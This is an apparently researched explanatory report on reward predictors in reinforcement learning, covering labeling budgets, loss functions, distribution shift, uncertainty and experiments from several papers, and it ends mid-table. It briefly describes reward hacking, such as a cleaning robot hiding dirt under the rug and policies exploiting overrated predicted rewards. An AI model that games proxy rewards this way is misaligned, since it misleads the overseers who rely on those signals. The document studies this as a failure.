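# Reward predictors trained on a few labeled episodes to score unlabeled ones

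## What problem does reward prediction solve?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, called the reward, for each attempt. Learning usually takes many scores, and for some tasks each one is hard to obtain. Suppose a robot learning to fold towels records 10,000 attempts over a few weeks, but the one expert who can judge a fold properly has time to score only 100 of them. The other 9,900 recordings show what the robot did and what happened to the towel, but they have no scores. In reward prediction, a statistical model fitted to the 100 scored attempts estimates scores for the rest, and the robot trains on those estimates.

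An *episode* is a single run of the task from start to finish, here one attempt at one towel. At each step t, the robot is in a state s (the position of its arms, the view from its camera) and takes an action a. The *policy* π is the rule the robot uses to choose actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is a policy with a high average return.

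The *true reward* is the score that the expensive procedure, such as an expert's judgment, a test or a measurement, would give. A *labeled episode* is a recorded run whose true reward is available to the learner, and an *unlabeled episode* is one whose true reward is not. The *reward predictor* is a model fitted to labeled episodes to estimate true reward, and its output is the *predicted reward*. Language model researchers call the predictor a reward model.

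Data can be easy to produce but slow or expensive to score outside robotics too. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. Software can list billions of valid molecules, out of an estimated 10⁶⁰ drug-like ones, but it takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars to confirm that chemists can make a given molecule, that it binds to its target and that it is not toxic. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the reward is the patient's outcome and measuring it requires expensive medical tests.

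An episode that nobody scores still has a definite reward, so a predictor can be right or wrong about it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a human supervisor who gives an agent rewards and then leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

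### The problem as Christiano posed it

Paul Christiano described the problem in an informal May 2016 essay, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. ("Semi-supervised" means learning from a mixture of labeled and unlabeled examples.) In his version, the learner runs episodes as usual but sees the reward for only some of them. The labels may arrive at random, or the learner may request them for episodes it chooses. The goal is to do well on all episodes, labeled or not.

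Christiano measured a learner's performance against both the number of episodes it runs (N) and the number of labels it uses (F). His example of a combined measure is N + 1000F, which counts one label as much as a thousand episodes. The towel robot's 10,000 attempts and 100 labels total 110,000 units. Labeling every attempt would have brought the total to 10,010,000, about 91 times as much. A method that needed 50,000 attempts but only 40 labels would total 90,000, which would make it better than both if it learned to fold equally well.

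The simplest way to handle unlabeled episodes is to ignore them and run an ordinary algorithm on the labeled ones. Christiano noted that this makes learning very slow, because the robot would make 10,000 attempts and learn from only 100. The first alternative he proposed, which this report covers, is to estimate an episode's reward and use the estimate wherever the label is missing.

A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a wider survey of accident risks that Christiano co-authored, described the same need. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The designers want the robot to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours to inspect each training episode, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those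 by hiding the mess under the rug. A small number of detailed evaluations would let the learner work out which of these signals predict the user's happiness after a full inspection, and under what conditions.

Supervised reward learning is the first approach that Amodei and colleagues listed. They said the learner should use some weighting or estimate of uncertainty, since an estimated reward deserves less confidence than a known one. They also pointed out that a learner can use unlabeled episodes without predicting any reward, by building a model of its environment from what followed each action. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10 percent of episodes. They thought this was quite likely to succeed because the reward in such tasks has a very simple structure.

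The terminology took time to settle. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (December 2016), Finn, Yu and colleagues applied Christiano's term to a different division, in which reward is available in some "labeled" environments but not in the others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presented a research program under the name "reward modeling", which covers the general strategy of learning a reward function from a user's feedback and, as a separate step, training a policy to maximize it.

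### What a label is worth

A learner that can ask for labels has to decide which ones are worth requesting. In work first presented at a 2016 workshop, Krueger and colleagues let the agent choose at every step both an action and whether to see the resulting reward for a fixed query cost c. The agent tries to maximize total reward, including the rewards it never sees, minus total query costs.

This is harder than ordinary trial and error, even in the simplest setting, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average payoffs. The usual measure is regret, the amount the agent loses compared with always picking the best option. Over n rounds, worst-case regret grows in proportion to n^(1/2) when rewards are free to see, but n^(2/3) when seeing each one subtracts c from the agent's total payoff. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 versus 10,000.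 The gap comes from options that are nearly equal. The agent loses little by trying the slightly worse one, but if it has to give up c for each observation, it loses the full c every time it checks, however small the difference between the options.

The agent also cannot value labels one at a time. A single extra label rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers only the next label's effect will stop requesting labels too early. A label's value depends on its chance of changing the policy, not on how much it improves the predictor's average accuracy, so some labels have no value. For example, every game of chess passes through the starting position exactly once whatever the players do, so knowing the reward for that position could not improve any move.

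### Why ordinary supervised learning does not cover it

Fitting a model to scored examples is supervised learning, one of the best understood parts of machine learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, state its usual assumption that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, and the learner wants a low expected error on that same distribution. If the expert scores a random 100 of the 10,000 towel attempts, the assumption is close enough to true for the other 9,900. It fails once the robot learns from the predicted rewards, because training changes the policy, and the new policy produces new kinds of attempts that the predictor also has to score. Unlike in most supervised learning, the predictions therefore affect all the later attempts the predictor is given.

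*Distribution shift* is the difference between the episodes the predictor was fitted on and those the current policy produces. Suppose a robot initially drags a towel flat in 99 of 100 attempts and flings it open in the air in the other. On a ten-point scale, the predictor is off by 0.1 points on drags and 4 points on flings. Its average error is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 4, or about 0.14 points, which looks excellent. If training then changes the policy so that it flings 80 percent of the time, the average error rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 4, or 3.22 points, even though the predictor has not changed. If the predictor's error is to overrate flings, training will favor them because of that error.

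Predictors can be wrong without any sign of it. Amodei and colleagues mention speech recognizers that are trained on clean recordings, perform very badly on noisy ones, and are often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

The difficulty remains even when the robot records nothing new and learns entirely from its stock of old attempts, because the policy that comes out will visit the recorded situations in different proportions. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, made this precise for a fixed collection of recordings. They proved that the gap in return between the best possible policy and the learned one is, with high probability, at most

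(a term that depends only on the recordings) + (2α / (1 − γ)) × √E[σ(s, a)²].

Here σ(s, a) is the predictor's uncertainty about the reward for action a in state s, and α sets the width of its confidence interval. The average E runs over the states and actions that the best policy visits, so only uncertainty about those states and actions adds to the bound. The proof assumes that rewards and state changes are both linear functions of known features, which is seldom true of real tasks. Also, nobody knows beforehand which states the best policy will visit.

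Zhang and colleagues therefore use an approximation that requests labels in states where the predictor is uncertain and from which the current policy can reach states that currently look valuable. In an artificial problem with 48 states that met the assumptions exactly, the policy reached 95 percent of the return achievable with every reward labeled after 12 labels chosen this way, compared with 132 chosen at random. With 32 states, the method needed 12 labels and random selection needed 36, so the number of labels saved depends heavily on the problem.

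### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

A predicted score can be uncertain for two different reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a word and a coin. Someone who knows no Swahili may be unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but could look it up in a dictionary. They may be just as unsure whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin further will not help. In reward prediction, aleatoric uncertainty takes the form of *label noise*, which is variation in the labels themselves.

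Both kinds of uncertainty arise with the towel robot. If the expert sees the same video twice, she may give it a 6 and then an 8, which is label noise. If she has never scored a fling, the predictor's uncertainty about flings is epistemic. Paying for more labels reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the label noise. Suppose her scores for one kind of attempt have a standard deviation of one point. After 100 such scores, the learner can estimate their average to within about 0.1 points (1/√100), so the epistemic uncertainty is nearly gone, but her next score will still vary by about a point.

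The division between noise and epistemic uncertainty depends on the predictor's inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes in its practical summary that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty but not noise, while measuring more features of each sample reduces noise but can increase epistemic uncertainty. For example, a second camera under the table might reveal a crease that explains why two attempts that looked identical received different scores. The predictor could then learn this difference, which had previously counted as noise, but it would have to learn it from more inputs.

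The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove also needs a qualification. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructed a case with two regions and a hidden coin flip. Labels in the first region are random and unrelated to the flip, while a label in the second reveals it. Even a million labels from the first region would not reduce the learner's uncertainty about the second, which a single label from the second would remove. If only a small share η of the labels comes from the second region, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

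A reward predictor has this problem whenever the expert scores only episodes from the old policy. Hundreds more scored drags may teach it nothing about flings, so the expert needs to score some flings too. Choosing episodes at random doesn't guarantee that. If 100 of the 10,000 recordings are flings, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 36 percent of the time.

Some researchers would drop the two-way division. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms have taken on too many meanings and now cause confusion. The distinction is still useful for a learner with a labeling budget, because more labels help when the learner lacks data but do little when the expert's own labels are inconsistent.

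### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Distribution shift is easier to control if there is a number for it. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the trained policy's behavior has moved from that of a reference policy, often the policy before training. For a set of possible behaviors x it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) × log(π(x) / π_ref(x)).

This measure averages the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes each behavior than the reference policy does, with the average taken over the new policy's own behavior. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and positive otherwise.

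If training moves the robot from 99 percent drags and 1 percent flings to 90 and 10, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01), or about 0.14. At 20 percent drags and 80 percent flings, it is about 3.19. If a policy adopts a behavior that the reference never showed, the divergence is infinite because the ratio has zero in its denominator. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the 80 percent case gives 1.54.

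KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the change did any harm. If a robot switched to flinging, the KL divergence would be 3.19 whether the predictor scored flings perfectly or was off by four points. Distinguishing the two cases would require true rewards for some of those flings.

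## How is the predictor fitted and the policy trained on its scores?

In its simplest form, reward prediction takes one pass through the data. For the towel robot, the steps are:

1. The robot records 10,000 attempts with its current policy.
2. The expert scores 100 of them, picked at random.
3. The learner sets 20 of the labeled attempts aside for checking.
4. It fits the reward predictor to the other 80.
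5. It compares predicted and true reward on the 20 it set aside, and adjusts the predictor if the errors are too large.
6. It uses the predictor to score the 9,900 unlabeled attempts.
7. It trains the policy on the scored attempts with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In *offline* reinforcement learning, step 7 uses only the existing recordings. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, 2020) did this with about 8,000 recorded episodes per task from a simulated robot arm. In *online* reinforcement learning, the robot keeps making new attempts during step 7, and the predictor scores each one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players online. They pointed out that once a predictor supplies the rewards, the problem is ordinary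 reinforcement learning, so any algorithm that suits the task can be used.

Step 3 sets some labels aside, even though there are so few, because a neural network can memorize 80 scores, which makes its error on those 80 a poor estimate of its error on the rest. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e (about 37 percent) of their labels for each predictor. They penalized large weights in the network and tuned the penalty to keep the held-out error between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of error when successes are rare. If only 1 percent of video frames show a folded towel, a predictor that always outputs "not folded" is 99 percent accurate. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with measures such as precision, the share of predicted successes that are real.

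### Losses for scores, successes and comparisons

Fitting the predictor means adjusting its parameters to make a *loss function* small. The loss function measures how badly the predictor matches the labels. The choice of loss depends on the kind of label the expert gives.

For numerical scores, the usual loss is the squared error, (R − R̂)², where R is the true return of an episode and R̂ is the predicted one. The average loss over the labeled episodes is lowest when the predictor outputs the average label for each episode. If the expert scores the same video 6 and then 8, the best prediction is 7.

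For labels of success or failure, the predictor outputs a probability of success p, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy,

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the attempt succeeded and 2.30 if it failed, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Sometimes the only labels are examples of success. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, had a few successful demonstrations and thousands of unlabeled episodes. Labeling every unlabeled episode as a failure would mislabel the successes among them, and a predictor that fit those labels perfectly would score those successes as zero. To correct for this, they assumed that a share η of the unlabeled episodes were successes. They estimated the loss on the real failures by taking the loss with all unlabeled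 episodes labeled as failures and subtracting η times the loss that the demonstrations would incur under the same label. They did not know η, and set it to 0.5 throughout. They also fitted the predictor on only half of the unlabeled episodes, so that it could not memorize a label of zero for the other half.

Experts may find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to put a number on either. The *Bradley–Terry* model, published in 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of the expert preferring attempt A to attempt B is

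P(A preferred to B) = exp(R̂_A) / (exp(R̂_A) + exp(R̂_B)),

which depends only on the difference R̂_A − R̂_B. The loss is −log P for whichever preference the expert expressed. If the predictor scores A one point above B, the model gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the expert agrees and 1.31 if she prefers B. Reward models for language models commonly use the same loss, with two responses to one prompt in place of two attempts, as Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe.

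Christiano and colleagues applied the model to video clips one or two seconds long, using the sum of predicted rewards over each clip as its score. Their one change was to assume that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. As a result, the predicted probability never rises above 95 percent, however large the difference in score.

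How well scores fit a comparison depends only on the difference between them, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. For example, scores of 3 and 2 fit a comparison as well as 103 and 102. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy on them.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons lose information, by fitting a second predictor to the exact total reward of each clip with squared error. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, even though the exact totals contain more information. They thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which makes the totals hard to fit. On Atari games, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.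 A program produced the labels in this test, so the result does not depend on people being inconsistent when they give numbers. They found that people were inconsistent too, which is a separate reason to prefer comparisons.

### Ridge regression on three episodes

For a simple enough predictor, the whole fit takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the predictor uses a single feature x, the number of times the robot smooths the towel with its hand, and predicts a return of w × x. The expert has scored three attempts with 1, 2 and 3 strokes, and their returns were 1, 2 and 2. *Ridge regression* chooses the weight w that minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty λw², which discourages large weights:

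(1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)² + (2 − 3w)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×2) / (1² + 2² + 3² + λ) = 11 / (14 + λ).

With a penalty of λ = 1, the weight is 11/15, or about 0.73. The predictions for the three attempts are 0.73, 1.47 and 2.2, and the largest error is about half a point.

The predictor scores an attempt with six strokes at 6 × 11/15 = 4.4, more than twice the highest return the expert has given. The labels barely support this, because the third stroke added nothing to the return. If returns level off at 2, the predictor overrates six strokes by 2.4 points, and a policy trained on its scores will learn to keep smoothing.

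Increasing the penalty is a poor remedy. Lowering the prediction at six strokes to 2 requires λ = 19, which also lowers the prediction at two strokes to 0.67, although the expert gave that attempt a 2. Changing the feature works better. If the predictor counts at most two strokes, the three attempts have feature values 1, 2 and 2, and the same labels and original penalty give w = 9/10 and a prediction of 1.8 at six strokes. The original prediction of 4.4 therefore comes mostly from assuming that the score is linear in the number of strokes. Testing on held-out attempts with one to three strokes would do little to reveal this problem, because neither predictor is off by much in that range.

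### Splitting an episode's score over its steps

The weight of 11/15 is also an estimate of the reward for a single stroke, although the expert scored only whole attempts. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, extended this calculation to every combination of state and action. They count how often each combination occurs in each labeled episode, and put the counts in a matrix D with one row per episode. With the episodes' returns in a vector V, the estimated rewards are

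r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV,

where I is the identity matrix. In the three-episode example, D is the single column 1, 2, 3, so DᵀD is 14 and DᵀV is 11.

Real tasks have too many states to count, so a neural network predicts the reward r̂(s, a) of each step instead. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, describe the standard loss for fitting it, which compares the episode's score with the sum of the predicted step rewards:

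(R − Σ r̂(s_t, a_t))².

This assumes that the score is roughly a sum over steps. That is reasonable for measures such as the distance a robot has run or the time it has taken, but less so for tasks with towels, where one careless movement at the end can ruin all the earlier work.

Even where the assumption holds, the labels may not determine the split. Suppose every labeled attempt consists of one drag and one fold and scores 7. Rewards of 7 for the drag and 0 for the fold fit perfectly, but so do 0 and 7, or 3.5 and 3.5. For a new attempt with ten drags and no fold, these three predictors give 70, 0 and 35. One labeled attempt with a different mixture would determine the split. If two drags and a fold score 9, a drag must be worth 2 and a fold 5. But 100 labeled attempts of 400 steps each provide only 100 scores for 40,000 steps, so many splits usually still fit. Ren and colleagues call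 the problem ill-posed for this reason, and note that some splits that fit the scores are of little use for training a policy.

Something other than the labels then has to choose among the splits. A small ridge penalty favors 3.5 and 3.5, because that split has the smallest sum of squares. Ren and colleagues get a similar effect by predicting an episode's score from a random sample of its steps. With K steps sampled out of T, the loss is

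(R − (T/K) × Σ r̂(s_t, a_t))²,

where the sum covers only the sampled steps. In the two-step example with K = 1, the 7-and-0 split predicts a total of either 14 or 0, and both are off by 7. The even split predicts 7 whichever step is sampled. Ren and colleagues proved that, on average, sampling adds a penalty equal to the variance of the sampled estimate, so smaller samples push harder toward equal rewards. They found the penalty crucial to performance on simulated robots. It is still only a preference for evenness, and in the example it would give the wrong answer if a drag is really worth 2 and a fold 5.

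*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) proposes another way to choose step rewards. It cuts each episode in two at some step and fits a score to each part so that the two scores add up to the score of the whole episode. A step's reward is the change in the first part's score when that step is added. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) addresses the same problem in conversations that have a single overall score, and describes Ren and colleagues' sampled loss as a way to divide that score.

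### Where predicted reward enters training

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the oldest of them, REINFORCE (1992), the direction of adjustment is the average over episodes of

(Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)) × R̂,

with the predicted return R̂ in the place where the true return would normally stand. The gradient ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. Each episode therefore makes its own actions more likely, in proportion to its predicted return.

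Current versions first compare each episode with others. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), which trains robot policies, takes each episode's predicted score, subtracts the mean of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every step in an episode gets the resulting score, so the method doesn't have to divide the score among steps. Four towel attempts with predicted scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6 would get −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the actions in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely.

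This determines which of the predictor's errors matter. If it overrates all four attempts by three points, the normalized scores stay the same, so the error does no harm. But scores of 4.99, 5, 5 and 5.01 also become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. A difference of a hundredth of a point, which may be only prediction error, then moves the policy as much as a real difference of a point. With success-or-failure labels, as Tao and colleagues note, a group whose members all succeed or all fail has no effect on the policy. A predictor that outputs decimals will almost always give the members of such a group slightly different scores, so the group will still affect the policy.

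Q-learning works through estimates of future return. Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward. The algorithm repeatedly moves this estimate toward a target,

r̂(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If the predicted reward is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state is 4, the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. Because each target includes the next estimate, errors add up along an episode. A predictor that overrates every step of some behavior by 0.1 will eventually raise its Q-values by 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 1 point when γ is 0.9 and 10 points when γ is 0.99.

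Żołna and colleagues used a variant in which the target averages over the current policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. Their policy learns by imitation, copying a recorded action only if its Q-value is higher than that of the action the policy would have chosen. Predicted reward can therefore affect which recorded actions the policy copies, but training never pushes the policy directly toward the action with the highest Q-value. Konyushkova and colleagues suggested that this is why the same algorithm still worked with learned rewards when another, D4PG, failed.

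### True reward where it is known, or predicted reward everywhere

Step 7 does not specify which reward to use for the 100 labeled attempts. One option is to keep their true rewards and use predictions only for the other 9,900. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) does this for models that handle both images and text. A program checks verifiable answers, such as solutions to equations, and a reward model scores open-ended ones. *MemReward* (2026) has true rewards for only some of a language model's outputs and predicts the rest from a network that links them to similar labeled outputs. *TraPO* (2025) also keeps the true reward on labeled problems, but it rewards the model for being consistent with itself on unlabeled ones.

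The other option is to use predicted reward for every episode. Żołna and colleagues scored their demonstrations with the predictor too, and *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) discards any recorded true rewards. This puts every episode on the same scale, though discarding correct labels seems wasteful.

The three-episode example shows why that can matter. An attempt with two strokes has a true return of 2 and a predicted return of 1.47. Suppose the expert happened to score mostly attempts in which the robot used its left hand. Left-handed attempts with two strokes would then mostly get 2 and right-handed ones 1.47, so training would favor the left hand even though the true returns are equal. With three strokes, training would favor the right hand instead, because the true return is 2 and the prediction is 2.2.

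Labeling at random largely removes this bias, because every kind of attempt then has about the same share of labels. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an extreme mismatch in which every unlabeled step gets a reward of zero. If a random 1 percent of steps have labels, the average reward of each action falls to 1 percent of its true value, so the best action doesn't change. The paper's bound on the learned policy's performance therefore includes no extra loss from wrong rewards in this case. Such a loss can appear when the share of labels differs between behaviors.

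The mismatch can be far worse if the predictor learned from comparisons, because its scores have no fixed zero point and may have a very different spread from the true rewards. Two papers trained models on the sum of two such mismatched signals for the same output. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), on image generation, combined a Bradley–Terry score with a 0-or-1 check of whether the image matched the request. A weighted sum often performed badly because the signal with the larger variance dominated. *Two is better than one* (2026), on language models, measured one signal's influence on the training gradient at roughly ten times the other's. Both papers solve this by normalizing each signal separately, within a group of outputs for the same prompt, before adding them.

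That remedy does not directly apply to a mixture of labeled and unlabeled episodes. If the expert scored mainly the better attempts, giving each set's scores a mean of zero would erase a real difference between the sets. It is safer to use held-out labels to convert predicted scores to the expert's scale.

Tao and colleagues had both a checker's verdict and a reward model's score for every answer to a set of math problems, and they too found that simply blending the two made training unstable. Their method uses the score only to rank answers with the same verdict. With its two range settings at 0.1, rejected answers get between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so no score can lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a small language model trained this way scored 66.3, against 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the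 reward model alone. The method also gave more weight to prompts on which the scores varied widely, so the new scale does not account for the whole gain. It also needs a verdict on every answer, which unlabeled episodes lack. The verdict can also be wrong. On 250 problems chosen for being hard to check, one widely used checker recognized only 38.6 percent of the correct answers.

Statisticians have a third option for a related task, estimating an average. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses predictions for every case and then corrects them with the errors found on the labeled ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is the average over all cases of

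R̂ + (ξ / p) × (R − R̂),

where p is the case's probability of getting a label and ξ is 1 if it got one and 0 otherwise. If the towel robot's 10,000 attempts have an average predicted score of 6, and the 100 labeled ones scored half a point below their predictions on average, the estimate is 5.5. It is unbiased however poor the predictor is, provided that the labeling probabilities are known and the choice of cases does not depend on their unseen rewards. This makes it useful for checking how good a set of recorded attempts really is. It would make a very noisy training reward, though, because with p = 0.01 a half-point error on one labeled attempt becomes a 50-point correction to that attempt's score.

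### A frozen or a refitted predictor

In the one-pass method, the predictor's parameters are frozen while the policy trains. The alternative is to keep refitting the predictor during training. Żołna and colleagues tried both and got similar results, which is unsurprising because they used a fixed set of recordings and added no new labels.

Online training is different because the policy's behavior changes as it learns, so the predictor has to score episodes unlike those it was fitted to (distribution shift). When Christiano and colleagues fitted the predictor only to comparisons from the start of training, it captured just part of the true reward and some policies behaved bizarrely. In their main method, they therefore kept collecting comparisons and refitting the predictor while the policy trained.

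Refitting the predictor can change the reward for the same action from one week to the next. Q-values learned from the old predictor's scores are then out of date, and so are any predicted rewards stored with the recordings. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because they cope better with changing rewards. Refitting also makes progress harder to measure. If the average predicted return rises from 5 to 6 under a frozen predictor, the policy's behavior must have changed, for better or worse, whereas refitting can produce the same rise without any change in behavior.

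## Does filling in missing rewards work, and how many labels does it take?

In simulated tasks, policies trained on predicted rewards often perform nearly as well as policies trained on true rewards, using between about ten and a few thousand labels. How much the predictor contributes is less clear, because some offline algorithms do almost as well when every missing reward is set to zero, and a few do well even when all the rewards are wrong.

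### Comparisons of short clips, 2017

The best-known demonstration, from 2017, is by Christiano and colleagues, who used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared pairs of short clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison. In separate runs, a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons instead. Other runs trained directly on the true reward.

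On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, policies did slightly better than with true reward. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because the predictor also rewards behavior that usually leads to a high reward, which makes the task easier to learn. A human comparison was typically between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. On a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

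The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, policies matched or came close to true-reward training on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. They learned more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and never caught up on *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. Human labelers made 5,500 comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as the program's 3,300. On *Qbert*, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game *Enduro*, training on human comparisons beat true-reward training because people rewarded any progress toward passing a car. Each task had only one run with human labels, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

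Each Atari label compared two 25-step clips, so 5,500 labels covered 275,000 of the 50 million training steps, or about 0.55 percent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Using fewer labels would have saved little money, though it would save more if the labels came from an expert who charges more.

Comparisons also worked for behaviors for which nobody had written a reward function. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

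The timing of the labels mattered too. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rest came at a gradually falling rate as the policy learned. Collecting all the labels at the start led to bizarre behavior. In *Pong*, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. A likely reason is that an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the predictor could learn little about winning from the early clips.

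### Labels for recorded episodes, 2019 and 2020

The next tests trained policies offline. For *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi et al., 2019), annotators drew a curve for each recorded episode, higher where the robot was doing better. A single sketch labels every step. According to Konyushkova and colleagues, the heights are not very precise in absolute terms, so the predictor learns from their ranking.

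Żołna and colleagues tested their method, ORIL, on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. Each task had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They took a random sixteenth of the successes as demonstrations and hid the rewards of the other episodes. They compared the predictor with *behavior cloning*, which copies recorded actions without using rewards, and with a "flat" reward of 1 for every step of a demonstration and 0 for every other step. The table gives average returns over three runs, and its behavior cloning results are from the better of two versions.

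| Task | Demonstrations | Behavior cloning | Flat reward | Reward predictor | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put block in box | 161 | 180 | 302 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 189 | 146 | 100 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 189 | 181 | 58 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 298 | 210 | 208 | 257 | 300 |

Training on the predictor's rewards achieved between 69 and 94 percent of the return from training on true rewards, and always beat behavior cloning. On the insertion task, performance rose as Żołna and colleagues added unlabeled episodes to the same 189 demonstrations. On the box task, however, the flat reward did almost as well as the predictor.

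On nine other control tasks with between 1 and 53 demonstrations each, ORIL did best on five, about as well as behavior cloning on three, and worse on one. On the tasks that were also run with 2.5 or 10 times as many demonstrations, the increase made little difference to ORIL.

Konyushkova and colleagues used the same four arm tasks to compare two kinds of label. The first identified 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, but not when each success occurred. The second marked every step as a success or failure, but for only 16 to 47 episodes. With either kind, policies could perform nearly as well as with the true reward, while behavior cloning achieved between a third and two thirds of the true-reward results. They concluded that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations, but can compensate for having only 20 to 50.

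The step labels worked reliably only when the predictor also trained on unlabeled episodes, with every step in them provisionally labeled zero. Otherwise, the policy was sometimes no better than behavior cloning. Using up to eight times as many labeled episodes made little difference once the unlabeled ones were included.

The insertion task involved more labeling than the figure of 16 episodes suggests. At up to 400 steps each, those episodes could need 6,400 individual labels. Konyushkova and colleagues also labeled 101 more episodes to choose among candidate predictors, for a total of 117. Someone with only 16 labeled episodes would have much less evidence for choosing a predictor.

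They also found that predictors with low accuracy sometimes produced good policies, and described offline training as robust to noisy rewards. The policies may have been good because a rough reward is enough to learn these tasks, or because they didn't depend much on the reward at all.

### Filling in zeros

Yu and colleagues posed the strongest challenge to reward prediction in 2022. They gave every unlabeled step a reward of zero, a method they call *unlabeled data sharing* (UDS), and compared it with an ordinary predictor fitted to the labeled steps.

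In the first four rows of the table below, the learner had 10,000 labeled steps from an expert policy. The hopper is a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, and the ant is a four-legged robot in a maze. For each of the two door tasks, the learner had labeled recordings of that task and unlabeled recordings of other tasks. Hopper results are scores on a standard scale, and the others are success rates in percent.

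| Task | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zeros | Predictor | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | random policy | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper | medium policy | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| Ant | medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Ant | large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
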